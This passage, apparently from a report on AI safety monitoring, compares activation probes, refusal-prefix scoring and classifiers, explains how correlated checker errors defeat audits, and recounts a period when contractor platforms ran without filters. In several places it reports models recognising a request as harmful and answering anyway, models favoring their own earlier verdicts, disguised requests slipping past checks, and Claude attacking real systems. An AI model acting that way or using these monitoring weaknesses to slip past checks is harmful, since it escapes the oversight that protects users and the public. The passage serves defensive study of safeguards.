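Asking a model to review its own verdict didn't help. Biskupski and Kleber gave six models their original verdict and explanation and told them to correct any mistakes. Nearly every combination of model and instructions did worse, though GPT-4o's average drop was only 0.01. A fresh context stops a model from favoring its own actions, but much of that benefit could disappear if the software pastes the old verdict into the new conversation.

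### Signals from inside the model

A probe needs little extra computation because it uses activations the protected model has already computed. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 calculations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

Their probe scores the answer as the model writes it. During training they averaged its scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd word wouldn't trigger it. On about 7,000 exchanges from people trying to get past the safeguards, it did almost as well as a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests.

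Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Prefix Probing*, use a different signal, which is how likely the model is to begin its answer with a refusal. The method has four steps:

1. Before the system goes live, a search program finds openings that the model tends to use for harmless requests, such as "Sure!", and openings that it tends to use for harmful ones, such as "I can't assist". Thirty requests of each kind are enough for the search.
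2. When a request arrives, the software computes how probable each opening would be. The model doesn't have to write anything.
3. The software subtracts one average from the other: score = average log-probability of the refusals − average log-probability of the agreements.
4. If the score is above a threshold, the request counts as harmful.

Log-probabilities are negative, and a value nearer to zero means the opening is more likely. If the refusals average −1 and the agreements −4, the score is 3, which suggests a harmful request. With five openings of each kind, the check took 3 to 15 milliseconds, because the software reused what the model had already computed when processing the request.

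On five public test sets, the method's best average F1 score was 86.1, with Qwen2.5-72B, compared with 85.6 for the best of nine open safety classifiers. But Yang and colleagues used the three most successful of the eight models they tried for this comparison, and with Qwen3-32B the method scored only 78.6. On the one test set aimed at disguised requests, the three models scored between 80.8 and 82.1, while Qwen3Guard, a classifier from Alibaba, scored 89.7.

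That weakness makes sense because the score measures how strongly the model tends to refuse, rather than how it rates the request. A disguise that makes the model more likely to help should also lower the score.

The two things can come apart even without a disguise. Yang and colleagues took harmful prompts from a public moderation set and asked a model whether each was unsafe. They then let the same model answer normally and had a separate test judge the answer. In about 5 percent of all the harmful prompts, the model had recognised the harm and still gave a harmful answer. (The published examples are Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-8B.)

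A system that prompted the model for the label and acted on it would have stopped these answers. Prefix Probing might not have stopped them, because a model that is about to comply probably assigns a high probability to the prefix "Sure!".

A probe may have a similar problem when a model reasons before it answers. In the experiments by Yong and Bach, an excuse in the reasoning lowered the model's internal measure of harm. A probe that used only the latest activations could therefore give a lower risk score too. Keeping the highest score from any point in the exchange should reduce this problem but increase false alarms.

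### What "independent" means

Two checkers make independent errors if each is equally likely to miss a harmful item whether or not the other misses it. Suppose each misses 20 percent of harmful items. If their errors are independent, 4 percent of harmful items get past both (0.2 × 0.2). If they always miss the same items, 20 percent get past both, because the second checker catches nothing that the first missed.

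Using checkers from different companies doesn't make them independent. Rao and Callison-Burch collected 5,003 judgements from each of several models and compared them with human ratings. Besides the Decider and the three language models, they tested Jev, a commercial model that also returns only probabilities. Seven of their nine sets of items used graded scales, and on all seven the models agreed with one another more than with people. For essays by language learners, the average weighted kappa in Jev's comparison group was 0.38 between models and 0.18 between models and people.

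On six of the seven graded sets, Jev and all three language models also gave lower ratings on average than the human raters. The human raters put 36 percent of their essay ratings in the top two of five levels, while none of these models put more than about 4 percent there. Nearly half of the human essay ratings fell halfway between two levels, and the researchers rounded them up, which exaggerates the difference. The Decider, which the researchers added later, gave lower ratings on average than the human raters on only four sets.

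A shared bias would make models agree even if their other mistakes were unrelated, so the researchers tested whether it explained the agreement. They took Jev's 12 most confident errors from each graded set, 84 in all, and found that the language models gave the same wrong answer as Jev in 96.0 percent of cases. The expected share was 50.3 percent, based on how often each language model gave that wrong answer to other items with the same criterion and human rating. For the Decider's confident errors, the figures were 86.5 and 47.9 percent. More expensive models from the same three companies repeated Jev's errors almost as often.

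Some of these "errors" may come from flaws in the human ratings. Several people rated 72 of Jev's 84 items, and they disagreed on 62 of those. The models may also not have been given conventions that the raters knew. But a company that writes a short policy for two models could easily make the same omission, and both models would then be wrong on the same requests.

The downward lean also needs careful interpretation, because these were quality ratings. If models are reluctant to use the top of any scale, they will also rate serious risks too low. But if they are only being strict about quality, similar strictness about risk might make them rate it too high. Rao and Callison-Burch list reluctance to give top marks as one of several possible causes, but they can't tell from their data which ones apply.

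Shared errors weaken two popular remedies. One is to combine the verdicts of several models, but in this study the middle verdict was never clearly better than the best single model's verdict. The other is to get a second opinion only when the first model has low confidence. Language models repeated Jev's errors most often where Jev was most confident, and such a system never sends those verdicts for a second opinion. The psychiatric chatbots that missed emergencies were also highly confident.

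A different kind of signal seems to help more. Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of their probe and a text classifier were less closely related than the scores of two text classifiers. Combining the probe with the classifier stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers. This happened even though all three learned from the same pool of examples, and the probe's training labels came from yet another classifier. (The researchers chose the best mixture on the test data, which flatters the result slightly, but a plain average did nearly as well.)

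Sometimes the conversation doesn't contain the fact needed to judge the risk. The bookkeeper's agent had no information showing that "old_exports" held the only copy of the client records. A second model given the same request and list of folders would lack that information too, even if a different developer had made it. Both might rate the deletion as routine, but their agreement would only reflect the missing information. A program that searched the archive drive for another copy would be a far more independent check, even though it can't understand language.

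### Auditing two checkers

An audit can use two imperfect checkers to find each other's misses, provided that they work separately:

1. Have the model and the classifier label the same items, without giving either one the other's label or reasons.
2. Compare the labels and send every disagreement to a person who doesn't know which checker gave which label.
3. Have people confirm the items that both flagged, because two checkers can raise the same false alarm.
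4. Draw a random sample of the items that both labelled low, and have people label those as well.

Suppose the company behind the bookkeeper's agent audits 1,000 commands from its customers. People confirm 60 of the model's flags and 80 of the classifier's, including 48 commands that both flagged. Together, the model and the classifier have found 92 risky commands (60 + 80 − 48).

The overlap gives an estimate of how many there are in total. The model flagged 48 of the classifier's 80, or 60 percent. If it also flags 60 percent of all risky commands, its 60 flags imply a total of 100:

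estimated total = 60 × 80 ÷ 48 = 100

That leaves 8 that both missed. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate an animal population from two rounds of trapping.

The estimate assumes that the two checkers' errors are independent, and it is too low if they are positively correlated. In the next table, the company can observe the same counts as before, but half of the risky commands are unusual and both checkers do worse on them.

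| Risky commands | Number | Flagged by the model | Flagged by the classifier | Flagged by both | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 60 | 54 | 50 | 45 | 1 |
| Unusual | 60 | 6 | 30 | 3 | 27 |
| All | 120 | 60 | 80 | 48 | 28 |

The company would still calculate a total of 100, with 8 missed, when the true total is 120, with 28 missed. The checkers' errors are independent within each row and become correlated only when the rows are added together, because both checkers find the same commands easy. This makes the overlap larger than independent errors would, and dividing by a larger overlap gives a smaller total. The audit would also overstate both checkers' recall, putting the model's at 60 percent instead of 50 and the classifier's at 80 percent instead of 67.

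The estimate of 8 misses is best treated as a minimum, because most pairs of checkers probably find the same items easy. If the checkers had opposite strengths, the estimate would be too high. The counts of 60, 80 and 48 are consistent with either 8 misses or 28, so somebody has to look at the commands that neither checker flagged.

Say there are 900 of those, and people label a random 300. If 8 of the 900 are risky commands, the sample should contain two or three of them. If 28 are, it should contain about nine, and usually between 5 and 14. The company multiplies the number it finds by three to estimate the total. Finding none would suggest there are fewer than 8 among the 900, because a sample would miss all 8 only about 4 percent of the time.

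This works because risky commands are common in the example. Harmful conversations are much rarer in ordinary chat traffic, so it is better to sample the riskier kinds of items more heavily and adjust the count for the different sampling rates. If people label 1 in 3 unflagged deletions and 1 in 100 unflagged file edits, each risky deletion they find counts as 3 and each risky edit as 100.

The human reviewers in the audit also need more information than the checkers had. A reviewer who reads only the log of the "old_exports" deletion will probably call it routine too.

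### Traffic that no checker receives

Such an audit covers only the traffic that the company samples. If some traffic bypasses the checkers, overall recall is their recall on the traffic they receive multiplied by the share of all harmful items that they receive. For example, a classifier that receives 80 percent of harmful items and catches 95 percent of those catches 76 percent overall.

Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 describes such a gap, in which a setting for internal use switched off both blocking and logging. The gap lasted from May 2025 to April 2026 and affected the platforms where outside contractors rate and test the company's models. The Next Web reports that roughly 50,000 people produced about 133 million exchanges there without the biological-weapons filters. Outside vendors had vetted these people, and many vendors had weak screening. In its previous risk report, in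 February, Anthropic hadn't considered the platforms as a source of risk.

Better classifiers would have made no difference. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) makes the related point that there is a good chance people who claim to have got around the company's filters found a route with no filter, rather than a prompt that fooled the filter.

Claude Sonnet 5 later checked the messages sent during that period. All but 62 of the transcripts it flagged as high-risk came from the company's own teams or from safety testing. Staff read those 62 and 30 randomly chosen transcripts from the safety testing, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

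That is reassuring about the flagged transcripts, but finding out what Sonnet 5 missed would require checking a sample of the unflagged ones. Checking only people's messages also leaves out the model's answers, and Hu and colleagues found that a harmful answer can follow a prompt that looks safe. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap caused real harm, partly because most of the conversations were short. It also concluded that other gaps of this kind that it doesn't know about had become more likely.

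Companies leave some gaps in their safeguards on purpose. Outside organisations test Anthropic's unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards, because full safeguards would interfere with the tests. After the incidents in which Claude attacked real systems, Anthropic asked all of these organisations to commit to a set of precautions. It also extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal uses of agents.

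A company can look for accidental gaps without judging any content. For each route by which requests reach the model, it can compare the number of answers its servers sent with the number of labels the classifier recorded. Within the first month or so, this comparison would have shown millions of answers and no labels on the contractors' platforms.
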